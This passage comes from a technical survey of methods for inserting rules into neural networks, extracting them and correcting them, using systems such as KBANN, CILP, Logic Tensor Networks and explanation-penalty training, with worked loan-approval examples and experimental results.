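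Training from random starting weights can end in many different networks. A theoretical result by d'Avila Garcez and Odense shows how adding a rule to the training would ideally change the odds of each outcome. If a quarter of the runs would satisfy the rule anyway, adding it excludes the other three quarters and makes each remaining outcome four times as likely. The result describes the odds over many runs, not the effect on a particular network that somebody wants to correct. D'Avila Garcez and Odense also warn that in practice an added rule can alter the loss in complicated ways and make the desired outcome less likely.

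Any guarantee also depends on how one translates the network's states into statements. D'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that if any translation is allowed, every network encodes every set of rules. They cite a simple network that computes either "and" or "or", depending on how one groups its states. Someone could then "correct" a network by reading it differently, without changing its weights. A real counterexample would have to use the same translation before and after the revision.

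A general method would also have to handle corrections that a network cannot represent, either by adding units or by reporting that the correction is impossible. Suppose the expert wants to approve loans for people who have a steady income and either a repaid loan (*b*) or a home (*c*), but not both. The single loan unit cannot do this with any choice of weights and threshold. If *b* alone and *c* alone each raise an earner's total above the threshold, and an earner with neither falls short, then having both raises the total further, so the unit also approves earners with both.

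Guarantees are easier to obtain in restricted classes of networks. D'Avila Garcez and Odense describe an exact correspondence between Hopfield networks, which settle into stable states, and penalty logic, in which breaking a rule incurs a penalty. Every set of rules in this logic corresponds to such a network, and vice versa. In principle, someone could read out a network's rules, correct one and calculate the new weights exactly. But they caution that proving such a correspondence does not necessarily provide a practical way to translate between networks and rules.

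## The view that networks should be built to take rules in and give them out

Ordinary training doesn't determine what each of a network's hidden units (the units between inputs and outputs) stands for, so there is no obvious place to put a corrected rule. Some researchers therefore assign the meanings before training, by building the network from rules with a unit for each conclusion. If the units keep their meanings during training, an engineer can read a rule from its unit and knows where to put the corrected version.

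### From rules to units and links

Towell and Shavlik's *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) describes KBANN, an early system of this kind. KBANN turns a list of if-then rules, which may be incomplete and partly wrong, into a network meant to give the same answers. Facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and final conclusions become output units. Each condition of a rule becomes a link with weight 4, or −4 if the rule requires the condition to be false. The receiving unit's threshold, which Towell and Shavlik call its bias, is 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must be true.

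A rule with two conditions therefore has a bias of 6. If both conditions hold, the inputs add up to 8, which exceeds the bias by 2, and the sigmoid turns this into an output of 0.88. If only one condition holds, the sum falls short by 2 and the output is 0.12. Towell and Shavlik chose a weight of 4 because it worked well in practice.

When several rules lead to the same conclusion, each rule gets its own hidden unit, and the unit for the conclusion has a bias of only 2, so one active rule is enough to activate it. The rules can't share a hidden unit because, if one rule needed conditions 1 to 3 and another needed conditions 4 to 7, a single unit that fired for either would also fire for some mixture, such as 1, 3, 4 and 7.

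The bank's rule "*a* and (*b* or *c*)" (a steady income, and either a repaid loan or a home) becomes two hidden units, one for "*a* and *b*" and one for "*a* and *c*", both linked to a loan output. For an applicant with a steady income and a repaid loan, the hidden units output 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying each by 4 and adding them gives 4, and the loan output is then 0.88. For an applicant with only a steady income, both hidden units output 0.12 and the loan output is 0.26. If the bank counts any loan output above 0.5 as approval, the network matches the rules.

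But the small leftover outputs can add up. Suppose the bank had five rules, each requiring a steady income and one other condition. An applicant with only a steady income would half-satisfy all five, and five outputs of 0.12, each multiplied by the weight of 4, add up to 2.4, which is above the bias of 2. The network would approve the loan even though the applicant satisfies none of the rules. With four rules, the sum stays just below 2. A weight of 5, with biases to match, would fix the five-rule case, so the weight needed depends on the rules.

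The other steps of the translation prepare the network to learn what is missing from the rules. KBANN adds inputs that an expert considers relevant but that don't appear in the rules, and extra hidden units if the user asks for them. It then connects every unit to all the units one level below, giving the new links a weight of zero, and shifts all weights by tiny random amounts so that identical units don't learn the same thing.

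Backpropagation then trains the network on examples. A freshly compiled network gives confident answers even where its rules are wrong, so squared error, the usual loss at the time, was a poor choice. Under that loss, the adjustment at an output unit contains the factor output × (1 − output), which is about 0.01 for an output of 0.99, so a confidently wrong unit hardly changes. Towell and Shavlik used cross-entropy loss, which removes this factor from the adjustment, and found that it improved training time and accuracy on new cases.

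Towell and Shavlik also describe a penalty that keeps the network near its original rules. Each weight that has moved a distance d from its starting value adds d²/(1 + d²) to the loss, multiplied by a constant that sets the penalty's strength. With that constant set to 1, one weight that moves by 5 adds 0.96, while ten weights that each move by 0.5 add 2 in total. The penalty thus favours a few large changes over many small ones, which are harder to interpret. They did not use it in the experiments they reported, because interpretation was not the subject of that article.

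### The promoter experiment

The main test was to recognise promoters, which are short stretches of DNA that precede genes. Towell and Shavlik had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. M. Noordewier had drawn the rules from the biological literature. They required particular letters at two sites where a protein binds, about 10 and 35 places before the gene starts, and other patterns that affect the DNA's shape. Applied strictly, the rules rejected every sequence, including all 53 promoters, and so classified only half the sequences correctly.

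For the main comparison, Towell and Shavlik left out one sequence at a time, trained on the other 105 and tested on the one left out. They repeated this with eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of starting weights, training 11,660 networks in all. KBANN made fewer errors than six systems that learn from examples alone, including ordinary backpropagation networks and decision trees, and also made fewer errors than two methods proposed by biologists. The scoring was lenient to every learning system, because a sequence counted as an error only if the system misclassified it under most of the eleven orderings. The comparison may also have put one system, PEBLS, at a disadvantage, because Cost and Salzberg had reported only four errors for it on the 106 sequences, and Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce that result with their own version.

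With 80 training examples, KBANN's error rate was 7.5 per cent, or about two mistakes in a test set of 26. The rate for FOCL, which revises rules directly, was 14.2 per cent. Mooney and Shavlik (2021), in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, recall that KBANN had halved the error rate in an earlier gene-finding test.

The rules helped most when examples were scarce. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's with small training sets, and about four points lower with the largest set. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50 to approach its own.

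The second task was to find the places where a cell cuts superfluous pieces out of DNA, with sparser rules and 3,190 examples. With the largest training set, the ordinary network beat KBANN by two points. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept KBANN from reaching a solution very different from the one the rules describe. That hurts accuracy, but it would help someone who wants a correction to survive further training.

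They also tested KBANN with bad rules by damaging the promoter rules at random. KBANN still beat the ordinary network when they added one spurious condition for every two genuine ones, but it did worse when they reversed 30 per cent of the conditions, so that a rule required the opposite of what it should. Irrelevant conditions in an expert's rules therefore do much less harm to such a network than false ones.

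### Reading the refined rules

The companion extraction procedure is called MofN because it looks for m-of-n rules, like the tests in TREPAN's trees. Towell and Shavlik present it in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* as the last step of a process that inserts rules into a network, trains it and extracts the refined rules. MofN treats links of similar weight as interchangeable and counts them. A simpler method would search for every set of links strong enough to make a unit fire, but the number of sets quickly becomes unmanageable.

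Their example is a unit with seven inputs, A to G, and a bias of 10.9. Three links (A, C and F) have weights near 6, and the other four have weights near 1. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Group links with similar weights.
2. Replace the weights in each group with their average, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Remove groups that never change the outcome. One strong input and all four weak ones give 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is still below the bias, and two strong inputs give 12.2 without any help. The weak group goes.
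4. Retrain the biases with the weights held fixed.
5. State each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold.
6. Simplify where possible. Here the result is "if at least 2 of A, C and F, then Z".

This would take three lines of ordinary "and" rules, and the saving grows quickly as rules get larger. The DNA-cutting task includes a rule that at least 6 of 10 positions hold certain letters, which would take 210 lines of "and" rules to express.

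On both DNA tasks, the extracted rules made no more errors on new cases than the networks they came from. They were also more accurate on new promoters than the rules from EITHER, a system that revises rules without a network. Towell and Shavlik suspect that simplification removed details the network had learned from chance patterns in the training examples. The extracted promoter rules leave out much of the original theory, including the patterns that affect the DNA's shape, and allow imperfect matches at the two binding sites. EITHER dropped the same rules, which suggests that the examples did not support them.

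The promoter network had about 3,000 links. Its extracted rules fit on part of a page, but several are still weighted sums that could not be simplified into plain counts. Towell and Shavlik call the list "somewhat murky". They judged its readability by inspection and did not ask biologists to use it.

Towell and Shavlik measured the accuracy of these rules but not their fidelity to the network. Averaging weights, removing links and retraining biases all change the network, so the final rules describe a simplified copy. In the example, the unit that computes Z outputs 0.40 when one strong input and all four weak inputs are on, and 0.01 when only the strong input is on. The extracted rule rounds both outputs to "no", though a later unit may respond differently to them.

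MofN also assumes that training leaves the meaning of each unit mostly unchanged and that unit activations are nearly always close to 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik found that both assumptions held in trained KBANN networks. They add that networks with arbitrary starting configurations violate these assumptions, so MofN works only on networks built from rules.

### CILP and the consequence operator

CILP, the system that Bader and Hitzler single out for covering representation, learning and extraction, has a firmer mathematical basis. It works with logic programs, which are lists of rules and facts. Every program P has a consequence operator, T<sub>P</sub>, which takes a set of statements assumed to be true and returns everything that the program's facts and rules yield from them in one step.

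A program might have two facts, "steady income" and "repaid loan", and two rules: a steady income and a repaid loan together imply a loan, and a loan implies a repayment account. Applied to the empty set, T<sub>P</sub> returns the two facts. Applied to those, it returns the facts and the loan. The third application adds the repayment account. Further applications change nothing, so this final set is the meaning of the program.

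Hölldobler and Kalinke's translation puts the rule units in a hidden layer between an input layer and an output layer, which each have one unit per statement. One pass from input to output computes T<sub>P</sub> once, and feeding the outputs back into the inputs repeats the computation until the network settles, if it does. The network for a program whose only rule is "*p* if not *p*" never settles, because *p* keeps switching between true and false, so the result about settling requires some restrictions on how the rules are written.

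This design is good at carrying a correction through to its consequences. Because the account rule takes the loan statement as its input, correcting the loan rule also changes the decisions about repayment accounts.

Hölldobler and Kalinke proved that three layers of hard-threshold units are enough to compute any propositional program, one whose statements are simply true or false and contain no variables, and that two layers are not. D'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha extended the result to smooth units, which backpropagation can train. Their translation calculates how large the weights must be from the length of the rules and the number of rules that share a conclusion, so leftover outputs cannot add up to a false approval as they did with five rules and a weight of 4. This guarantee covers the network only before training. After training, extraction is the only way to find out which program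 the network computes.

CILP's extraction method, by d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, is provably sound. It orders the possible inputs so that it can skip some tests. All weights in the loan unit are positive, so if a steady income and a repaid loan are enough for approval, adding a home cannot reverse the decision, and the method can skip that case. If each input can only raise or only lower a given output, the method also finds all the rules. In other networks, an input may raise an output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. The method then extracts rules from smaller parts of the network and combines them cautiously, which keeps every rule true but can leave some out.

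Even in the favourable case, the work of extraction can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A unit that fires when any 10 of its 20 inputs are on has 184,756 different minimal "and" rules, and a complete list must include all of them, whatever ordering is used. MofN would express the same unit in one line, but there is no comparable proof that its rules are true of the trained network.

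### Rules corrected by data

KBANN belongs to a line of research from the 1990s called theory refinement, which took rules written by experts and revised them to fit examples. Mooney and Shavlik, who both took part in it, describe a range of methods. EITHER used logical reasoning to find gaps in a set of rules and filled them with rules learned from examples. FORTE revised rules that contained variables, and it debugged simple programs that students had written. RAPTURE used a form of backpropagation to adjust the degrees of certainty attached to rules. Mooney and Shavlik concede that theory refinement had less lasting influence than some other research of the period.

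Theory refinement uses examples to correct an expert's rules, whereas knowledge revision lets an expert correct what a network has learned from examples. Towell and Shavlik describe their process as one in which "symbolic knowledge is revised and corrected using neural networks". In knowledge revision, a lending expert might remove a home-ownership condition that a network learned from old decisions, because the expert judges those decisions to be wrong. A theory-refinement system given the corrected rule and the same decisions would restore the condition, which is right by its own standard of fitting the examples.

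ASSERT, a tutoring system from the same period, used this deliberately. Its designers gave it correct rules for a task and let it revise them until they reproduced a student's mistakes. The revisions then showed what the student had misunderstood. In a trial with 100 students on concepts from a C++ programming course, those who received feedback based on these revisions did significantly better on a later test than those who received only basic instruction.

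### Returning a corrected rule to the network

Refinement tools can still be used to make a person's corrections, because any rules KBANN can extract are close to a form it can take in. The simplest way is to correct the extracted rules and compile a new network from them, but this loses any detail that extraction left out. For example, when only one of A, C and F is on, the old unit for "at least 2 of A, C and F" output between 0.01 and 0.40, depending on its weak inputs, while the recompiled unit always outputs 0.12. Further training on the old examples could recover some of this detail, but might also bring back the mistake the person corrected.

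Because each rule has its own unit, engineers could also correct the trained network directly. In the bank's KBANN network, they could cut the link from the "*a* and *c*" unit to the loan output. If the other weights still had their initial values, an applicant with a steady income and a repaid loan would score 0.82, and one with a steady income and a home would score 0.18, as the expert asked.

After training, cutting the link that stood for the rule may not be enough. KBANN adds a link of weight zero from home ownership to the "*a* and *b*" unit. If training has raised that weight to 3, the unit now outputs 0.73 for an earner with a home and no repaid loan, the loan output is 0.72, and the bank still approves the loan. The engineers would have to extract rules from every unit that leads to the loan output and correct every rule that mentions a home. In a system by Katz that Towell and Shavlik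 discuss, training built new connections that bypassed the intermediate steps, and the network soon resembled the rules so little that nobody could read its changes as rules.

One can also add a rule and leave the old weights alone. Mooney and Shavlik note that KBANN can accept new rules during training. Their example is a teacher who watches a robot learn by trial and error and writes rules to prevent its mistakes.

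The same technique would work on the bank's original loan unit, which has weights (2, 1, 1) and a threshold of 2.5. Engineers could add a hidden unit for "steady income and a home, but no repaid loan" and link it to the loan unit with weight −4. The hidden unit would be built in the KBANN way, with weights 4, 4 and −4 and a bias of 6. For the applicants the expert objects to, it would output 0.88 and lower the loan unit's sum from 3 to about −0.5, so they would be refused. Applicants with a steady income who have repaid a loan would still get a new one, with or without a home. The applicant who has repaid only a fifth of an earlier loan, and who was approved under some corrected weights, would also be refused.

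This counts as write-back, and it requires only that the inputs have clear meanings. However, the exception leaves the old preference for homeowners in the network, and each further correction would add another exception. The teacher in Mooney and Shavlik's example also reacts to the robot's behaviour without first extracting a rule from the network.

Further training could still undo any of these corrections. In the DNA-cutting network, Towell and Shavlik froze the units that only defined terms. Engineers could protect a corrected rule in the same way, though this would somewhat limit what the network could learn.

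### Larger networks, relations and variables

The networks in these experiments were tiny by today's standards, and their inputs were named features, such as the letter at a given position. A photograph has no such features, and nobody can write rules about individual pixels. A defender of the approach can answer that inserting and extracting rules doesn't require a small feedforward network. Researchers have done both with deep belief networks, with mixed results. Tran and d'Avila Garcez later showed how to turn any propositional formula into a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one visible and one hidden layer that assigns a number called energy to each state. The states of lowest energy are exactly those that make the formula true. This extends the guarantee to another kind of network, but again only to networks built from a formula.

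A more basic limit is that the rules are propositional. First-order logic has variables for people and things, so it can express "whoever is given something owns it" as a single rule: Gives(*x*, *y*, *z*) implies Owns(*y*, *z*). A propositional network needs a separate copy for every combination of giver, receiver and gift, which means a million copies for 100 names. An expert correcting the rule would have to correct every copy. If the language also has functions, such as "the mother of", there are infinitely many names, and no finite network can hold all the copies.

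A network that stored the rule only once would have to ensure that the *y* who receives is the same *y* who owns. Bader and Hitzler explain that this problem, called variable binding, is hard for neural networks because one part of a network does not have access to the detailed pattern of activity in another. SHRUTI, a system by Shastri and Ajjanagadde, solves it by making the units for "receiver" and "Josephine" fire at the same moment, which marks Josephine as the receiver. However, SHRUTI cannot handle functions, and its unusual design rules out the standard training methods.

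Others kept standard networks and changed how statements are encoded. One can number all the statements in the language and write a 1 in the *n*th decimal place if statement *n* is true and a 0 if it is false. An infinite set of truths then becomes a single number, and the consequence operator becomes a function from numbers to numbers, which a network can approximate. Researchers proved that these approximations can be arbitrarily accurate for fairly general classes of programs, but a practical way to construct the networks appeared only in 2005.

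This solution loses much of what made KBANN and CILP attractive for revision. Bader and Hitzler write that the practical version spreads its encoding diffusely over several units. Because no unit stands for a rule any more, an engineer with a corrected first-order rule faces the same difficulty as with an ordinary trained network. Propositional systems have been easier to extend. CILP's developers adapted it to rules about necessity and possibility and to rules that take priority over one another.

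### Revising the theory with learned concepts

NeTheR, a recent system presented by Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues (2026) in *Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention*, keeps the rules as the model instead of translating them into a network. It applies theory refinement to data that rules cannot process directly, such as photographs. The system starts from an expert's formula and improves it one step at a time. Each step can remove a condition, add one that refers to a labelled feature, or add a "neural concept", a small network that takes the raw data as input and returns a probability.

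In their example, an expert wants to pick out photographs by Alice or Bob that show a bird or a fish, except that Alice's must not show an animal that can fly. The expert writes "(Alice or Bob) and (hollow bones or gills)". This formula misses penguins, whose bones are not hollow, and omits the exception for Alice. NeTheR could add "no hollow bones" to Alice's part of the formula and place a neural concept beside "hollow bones or gills". With enough data, that concept might learn to recognise wings.

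Training a network for every possible position would take too long, so NeTheR first estimates how much a new concept at each position could improve the formula's F1 score. It finds the examples whose classification could change at that position, then calculates the score twice, once as if the new concept got all of them right and once as if it got all of them wrong. F1 is 1 when the formula selects exactly the right examples, and it falls with each example the formula wrongly includes or leaves out.

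In a worked example with ten photographs, the formula starts with a score of 0.55. Adding a neural concept at one position could change the score to anything from 0.50 to 0.86, while adding the best ordinary condition would certainly raise it to 0.77. If NeTheR estimates the concept's score as the midpoint of its range, 0.68, it adds the ordinary condition. If earlier concepts got 80 per cent of the way from their worst possible score to their best, the estimate is 0.79 and NeTheR trains the concept instead. The full method also accounts for the uncertainty of each estimate.

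Bocklandt and colleagues tested NeTheR on nine datasets, six of them with images. For each dataset they generated 24 target formulas, deleted variables from them to create faulty formulas, and used NeTheR to repair these. Average F1 started between 0.74 and 0.80 and rose by 0.07 to 0.15 on every dataset. A neural network given only the raw data scored below the faulty formula on seven of the nine. On two image datasets, attaching one neural concept with "and" and another with "or" to the whole formula worked slightly better than NeTheR.

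This test suited NeTheR because the starting formulas were only a few steps away from the targets. In a second test, the starting formulas were decision trees learned from data. NeTheR improved them on all six image datasets but made them worse on the other three, which contained music and time series. On those three, the neural concepts raised F1 by 0.12 on the data used to choose revisions but lowered it by 0.04 on new data. Bocklandt and colleagues attribute the difference to the image networks having already learned general visual features, while the other networks started from scratch. Ordinary conditions and removals brought smaller but steadier gains.

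NeTheR revises the theory itself, and Bocklandt and colleagues contrast it with KBANN on this point. The formula itself produces the answers, so no separate network has to be updated to match it. The corrections come from examples, as in the older systems, but a user can mark parts of the formula as fixed. An expert could therefore delete a condition, mark that part as fixed and let the system revise the rest.

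The neural concepts lack this openness. Each is a trained network whose meaning nobody chose in advance, and NeTheR does not change it after training, though it may remove it from the formula. An expert who suspects that the "wings" concept is responding to blue sky can delete it or restrict where it applies. Correcting the concept itself would require finding out what it has learned and changing its weights, and the formula does not help with either.

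## The view that corrections should be taught by further training

To edit a rule by hand, an engineer must first find the units that carry it. Gradient descent needs no such search because it adjusts every weight, regardless of what the weight represents. Further training can therefore teach a correction to an ordinary network, even one with a distributed representation, provided that somebody can express the correction as part of the loss. Some researchers turn the corrected rule into a loss. Others penalise the network for relying on features that a person has marked as irrelevant, without stating the rule.

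### Turning a rule into a loss

In strict logic a rule is either true or false, so it gives gradient descent as little direction as a hard threshold does. Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), a framework Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, instead gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A predicate such as "gets a loan" becomes a function that takes an applicant and returns a degree of truth, and a neural network can serve as that function.

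LTN calculates the truth of longer statements with fuzzy logic, which comes in several versions. Wagner (2022), in *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, a doctoral thesis, used the product for "and" and an operator named after Reichenbach for "if". With the usual "not", this gives:

- "not *x*" has the truth 1 − *x*
- "*x* and *y*" has the truth *x* × *y*
- "if *x*, then *y*" has the truth 1 − *x* + *xy*

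Suppose the bank's expert writes the correction as "anyone with a steady income and a home but no repaid loan does not get a loan". For an applicant who fits this description, the condition has a truth of 1. The loan unit, with its original weights and a sigmoid, outputs 0.62, so "does not get a loan" and the whole rule both have a truth of 0.38. For the other seven combinations of inputs, the condition is false, so the rule is fully true.

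Because the rule applies to "anyone", its truth values for individual cases must be combined into one number. LTN usually does this by subtracting each value from 1, averaging the squares of the differences, taking the square root and subtracting the result from 1. Over the eight combinations this gives 0.78. The score is high even though the unit breaks the rule in the only case the rule covers, because the other seven cases satisfy it automatically. The truth value of a general rule is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases were included.

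Training adjusts the weights to maximise the combined truth of all the rules in a knowledge base. The expert's rule would not be enough, since a unit that refuses everybody satisfies it perfectly. To preserve the approvals the expert agrees with, the engineers would also need the old examples or a second rule, such as "anyone with a steady income and a repaid loan gets a loan".

### The quagga

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tried this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They connected the logic to the network through concept probes. Each probe takes the activations of one layer and returns the degree to which an image shows a concept such as stripes. They fitted each probe on 150 images with the concept and 150 without it. In the thesis, Wagner discarded concepts whose probes were less than 85 per cent accurate, on the grounds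 that the network had not learned a distinct representation of them.

The probes had shown that the network classified nearly anything horse-like and striped as a zebra, including the quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez supposed that a user wanted to exclude quaggas. They added a probe for "black and white" and a new rule that anything horse-like and striped but not black and white is not a zebra.

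Five iterations of retraining raised the rule's truth from 0.09 to 0.94, after which the zebra score of the quagga picture was 0.08. The statement "horse-like and striped" still had a truth of 0.97 for that picture, so the correction changed the classification without erasing the concepts behind it. The example covers every step of write-back, including a second extraction that returns the corrected statement.

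This is weak evidence. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report no accuracy for the retrained network, either on ordinary zebras or on ImageNet's other classes. A network that never classified anything as a zebra would satisfy the new rule completely, so a truth of 0.94 doesn't show that the network still recognizes ordinary zebras. They also don't say which images they used to calculate the truth value. Ordinary zebras are black and white and satisfy the rule automatically, so an initial truth as low as 0.09 suggests that nearly all the images were of the kind the rule excludes. The only individual result they give after retraining is for one picture of a quagga.

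The probes add another uncertainty because they take their input from activations that retraining can change. The truth of a rule could rise because "black and white" now means something else inside the network. In their later paper on alignment, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez discuss reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies a rule using concepts that differ from the human ones. They hope that people who query the network repeatedly will notice such cases and correct them with further rules.

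### Fairness rules

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez first tested their work on fairness, which Wagner describes in detail, on simulated data. The SHAP explanations of a trained network showed that gender influenced its predictions. Wagner divided men and women into matching risk classes and added rules that required the same prediction for a man and a woman in the same class. Further training with these rules reduced a measure of disparity from 0.64 to less than 0.001.

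Real data often come without agreed risk classes. For three public datasets, on income, credit risk and repeat offending, Wagner therefore used the trained network's outputs to sort each protected group and its counterpart into five equal-sized bands. The rules then required equal treatment of corresponding bands. These rules had a truth value below 0.5 before further training, and afterwards the networks met the thresholds for two standard measures of fairness. Wagner also reports higher accuracy than a rival method that builds fairness into a neural network's loss, but the rival method's figures came from its developers, who used larger and more carefully tuned networks.

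These experiments show that a loss made from rules can change a network's behaviour across a whole dataset without ruining its accuracy. But the rules hold only on average. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez explain that if the method combines cases by a plain average, the two groups should default equally often on average, so particular people can still be treated unequally. A lending expert who objects to counting home ownership wants the correction to apply to every applicant.

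### Penalising wrong reasons

People can often tell that a network relies on the wrong feature without being able to write down the right rule. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a loss for this situation:

L = −Σ<sub>n</sub>Σ<sub>k</sub> y<sub>nk</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub>Σ<sub>d</sub> (A<sub>nd</sub> · ∂/∂x<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub>)² + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>²

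Here n indexes the examples, k the possible answers and d the input features. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The label y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the network's probability for answer k, so the term is large when the correct answer gets a low probability.

The middle term is the explanation penalty. A person supplies a mask, A, where A<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if feature d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative, or input gradient, measures how much the log-probabilities change when that feature changes slightly. Squaring it penalizes changes in either direction, and features with a mask value of 0 add nothing to the penalty. The final term, where θ<sub>i</sub> are the weights, only discourages large weights.

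In the loan unit, the penalty distinguishes two networks that the corrected rule cannot. The weights (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0.4) both satisfy the rule "*a* and *b*" on 0/1 inputs, but the second set still gives some weight to owning a home. If the expert marks home ownership as irrelevant, then for an applicant with a steady income, a repaid loan and a home, the squared gradient is 0.40 with the original weight of 1 on home ownership, 0.03 with a weight of 0.4, and 0 with a weight of 0.

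However, the penalty can't correct the bank's old decisions. With a weight of 0 on home ownership, the unit gives the same score to two earners without a repaid loan, even if only one owns a home. If one is still labelled as approved and the other as refused in the training data, no output fits both labels, and the penalty doesn't determine which is right. The engineers would have to relabel those cases. The penalty works best when the answers in the data are correct and a misleading feature happens to predict them.

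Ross and colleagues built test data of this kind from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a random corner of every picture. Its shade depended on the digit in the training pictures and was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in training and 55 per cent on the test. When they masked the squares, test accuracy rose to about the 96 per cent that the same network achieved on normal digits. In another experiment they mixed measurements of irises into data about breast cancer. Removing the iris measurements from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent, but made almost no difference to a network trained with the penalty.

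The strength of the penalty, λ<sub>1</sub>, is hard to choose. Engineers normally tune such settings on held-out data, but these data usually contain the same misleading feature, so a network that uses it scores better. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two terms roughly equal in size. If the penalty is far too strong, the network does no better than guessing.

### Explanatory interactive learning

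The experiments of Ross and colleagues start with a finished mask. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a procedure for obtaining corrections from a person one example at a time, which they call explanatory interactive learning. Their method, CAIPI, repeats these steps:

1. Choose an informative example, often one about which the model is uncertain.
2. Predict its label.
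3. Explain the prediction with LIME, a method that fits a simple surrogate to the model's behaviour around that one example.
4. Ask a person to check the prediction and the explanation.
5. Add the person's corrections to the training data and fit the model again.

If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies only the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have mattered. CAIPI then makes counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the same label but random or substituted values in those parts. A counterexample might replace an irrelevant word in a document or change whether a loan applicant owns a home.

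*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) explains why this works for a simple linear classifier. If two copies of an example differ in only one feature and must receive the same score, the weight on that feature must be 0. Counterexamples push the classifier towards this condition without access to its weights, so they also work with models that have no gradients.

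They compared both kinds of correction on a version of the grey-square test with pictures of clothes. The network scored 48 per cent without corrections, 82 per cent with one counterexample per training picture, and 85 per cent with three, the same as with the explanation penalty. A simulation stood in for the person and marked every irrelevant part correctly, so these figures are for perfect feedback.

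Their main application used photographs of sugar beet leaves, some of them infected with a fungus. A network using hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph, reached 99 per cent accuracy, but its explanations showed that it recognised infected samples by the jelly under the leaves. A plant physiologist decided that the background should never influence the classification, and the researchers masked it. Because individual pixels mean little, they applied the penalty to the last convolutional layer, where activations still correspond to regions of the image.

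After correction, the network relied on the leaves, often on the disease spots, and accuracy fell from 99 to 95 per cent. The researchers had no test images without the misleading jelly background, so they overwrote it with average values. On two such tests, correction raised accuracy from 81 to 87 per cent and from 50 to 82 per cent, so the original network's higher score had evidently depended on the jelly. With ordinary colour photographs, no setting of the penalty fully stopped the network from using the background, perhaps because they contain less information about the disease.

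Such results can be hard to interpret. In a third test, a network had learned to recognise horses by a source tag in one corner of the horse pictures in a public image collection. The correction moved the network's explanation away from the tag, but test accuracy dropped from 78 to 73 per cent. If the horse pictures in the test set also carry the tag, part of that drop may be because the network lost an unfair advantage, but we can't tell how much from the accuracy figures alone.

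### Correcting concepts instead of regions

A mask over part of an image can't express every objection. If a network recognises a cube by its grey colour, a mask can't separate the colour from the cube, because both are in the same place. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, created the CLEVR-Hans datasets of computer-generated scenes of simple objects to test this case. In the smaller dataset, the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training but can be any colour in the test set. The second class contains a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in training. The third class has no misleading feature.

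Their alternative to an ordinary image network has two parts. The first turns the picture into a table of each object's shape, size, colour and material, and the second classifies the scene from that table. An explanation then shows which entries mattered, and a person can correct those entries. The table below gives accuracy on the test pictures. Every network scored at least 96 per cent on held-out pictures with the misleading features.

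| Network | Smaller dataset (3 classes) | Larger dataset (7 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network, corrected with image masks | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Network with object table | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Network with object table, corrected by concept | 91.3% | 95.0% |

Masks barely helped on the smaller dataset, whereas correcting the table entries added almost ten points. But the feedback was the true rules for each class, so the simulated person already knew the complete solution. The researchers also used a ready-made module to produce the table and corrected only the part that reasons from it.

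In a more realistic test, they gave a single instruction for all pictures, that the colour grey should never matter. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0 to 83.6 per cent, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent. If the classes are equally large in the test set, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to 83 per cent. The results varied considerably between the five runs, but this fall looks like a substantial side effect of a correction that was true for every class.

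### Reveal to Revise

Checking explanations one at a time is slow. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, automated much of the work and applied it to networks that had already been trained. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Reveal the misleading feature, either by grouping many explanations and looking for unusual clusters or by displaying the pictures that best represent each concept in the network.
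2. Fit a concept probe for the feature and trace its score back to the pixels, which produces masks automatically.
3. Revise the network by further training with a correction method, such as the penalty of Ross and colleagues.
4. Test the network again, including on pictures to which the misleading feature has been added.

The researchers used photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of children's hands. In the skin photographs, networks had learned to rely on sticking plasters, rulers and pen marks. The X-rays were for estimating bone age, and a letter "L" on them marks the side of the body. Because the pictures scale all hands to a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand, and the network had learned to use this. The researchers also inserted artificial text into some skin pictures of one class, so that they knew exactly what the network should ignore.

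The next table shows how the penalty affects three common image networks. "Relevance" is the share of the explanation that falls on the misleading feature. Each arrow goes from the result of further training without a correction to the result of further training with the penalty.

| Network and feature | Relevance (%) | Accuracy with feature added (%) | Accuracy on original pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
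| VGG-16, plaster | 45.5 → 14.3 | 71.5 → 74.4 | 80.1 → 78.0 |
| VGG-16, artificial text | 76.3 → 12.0 | 19.1 → 32.4 | 86.9 → 85.4 |
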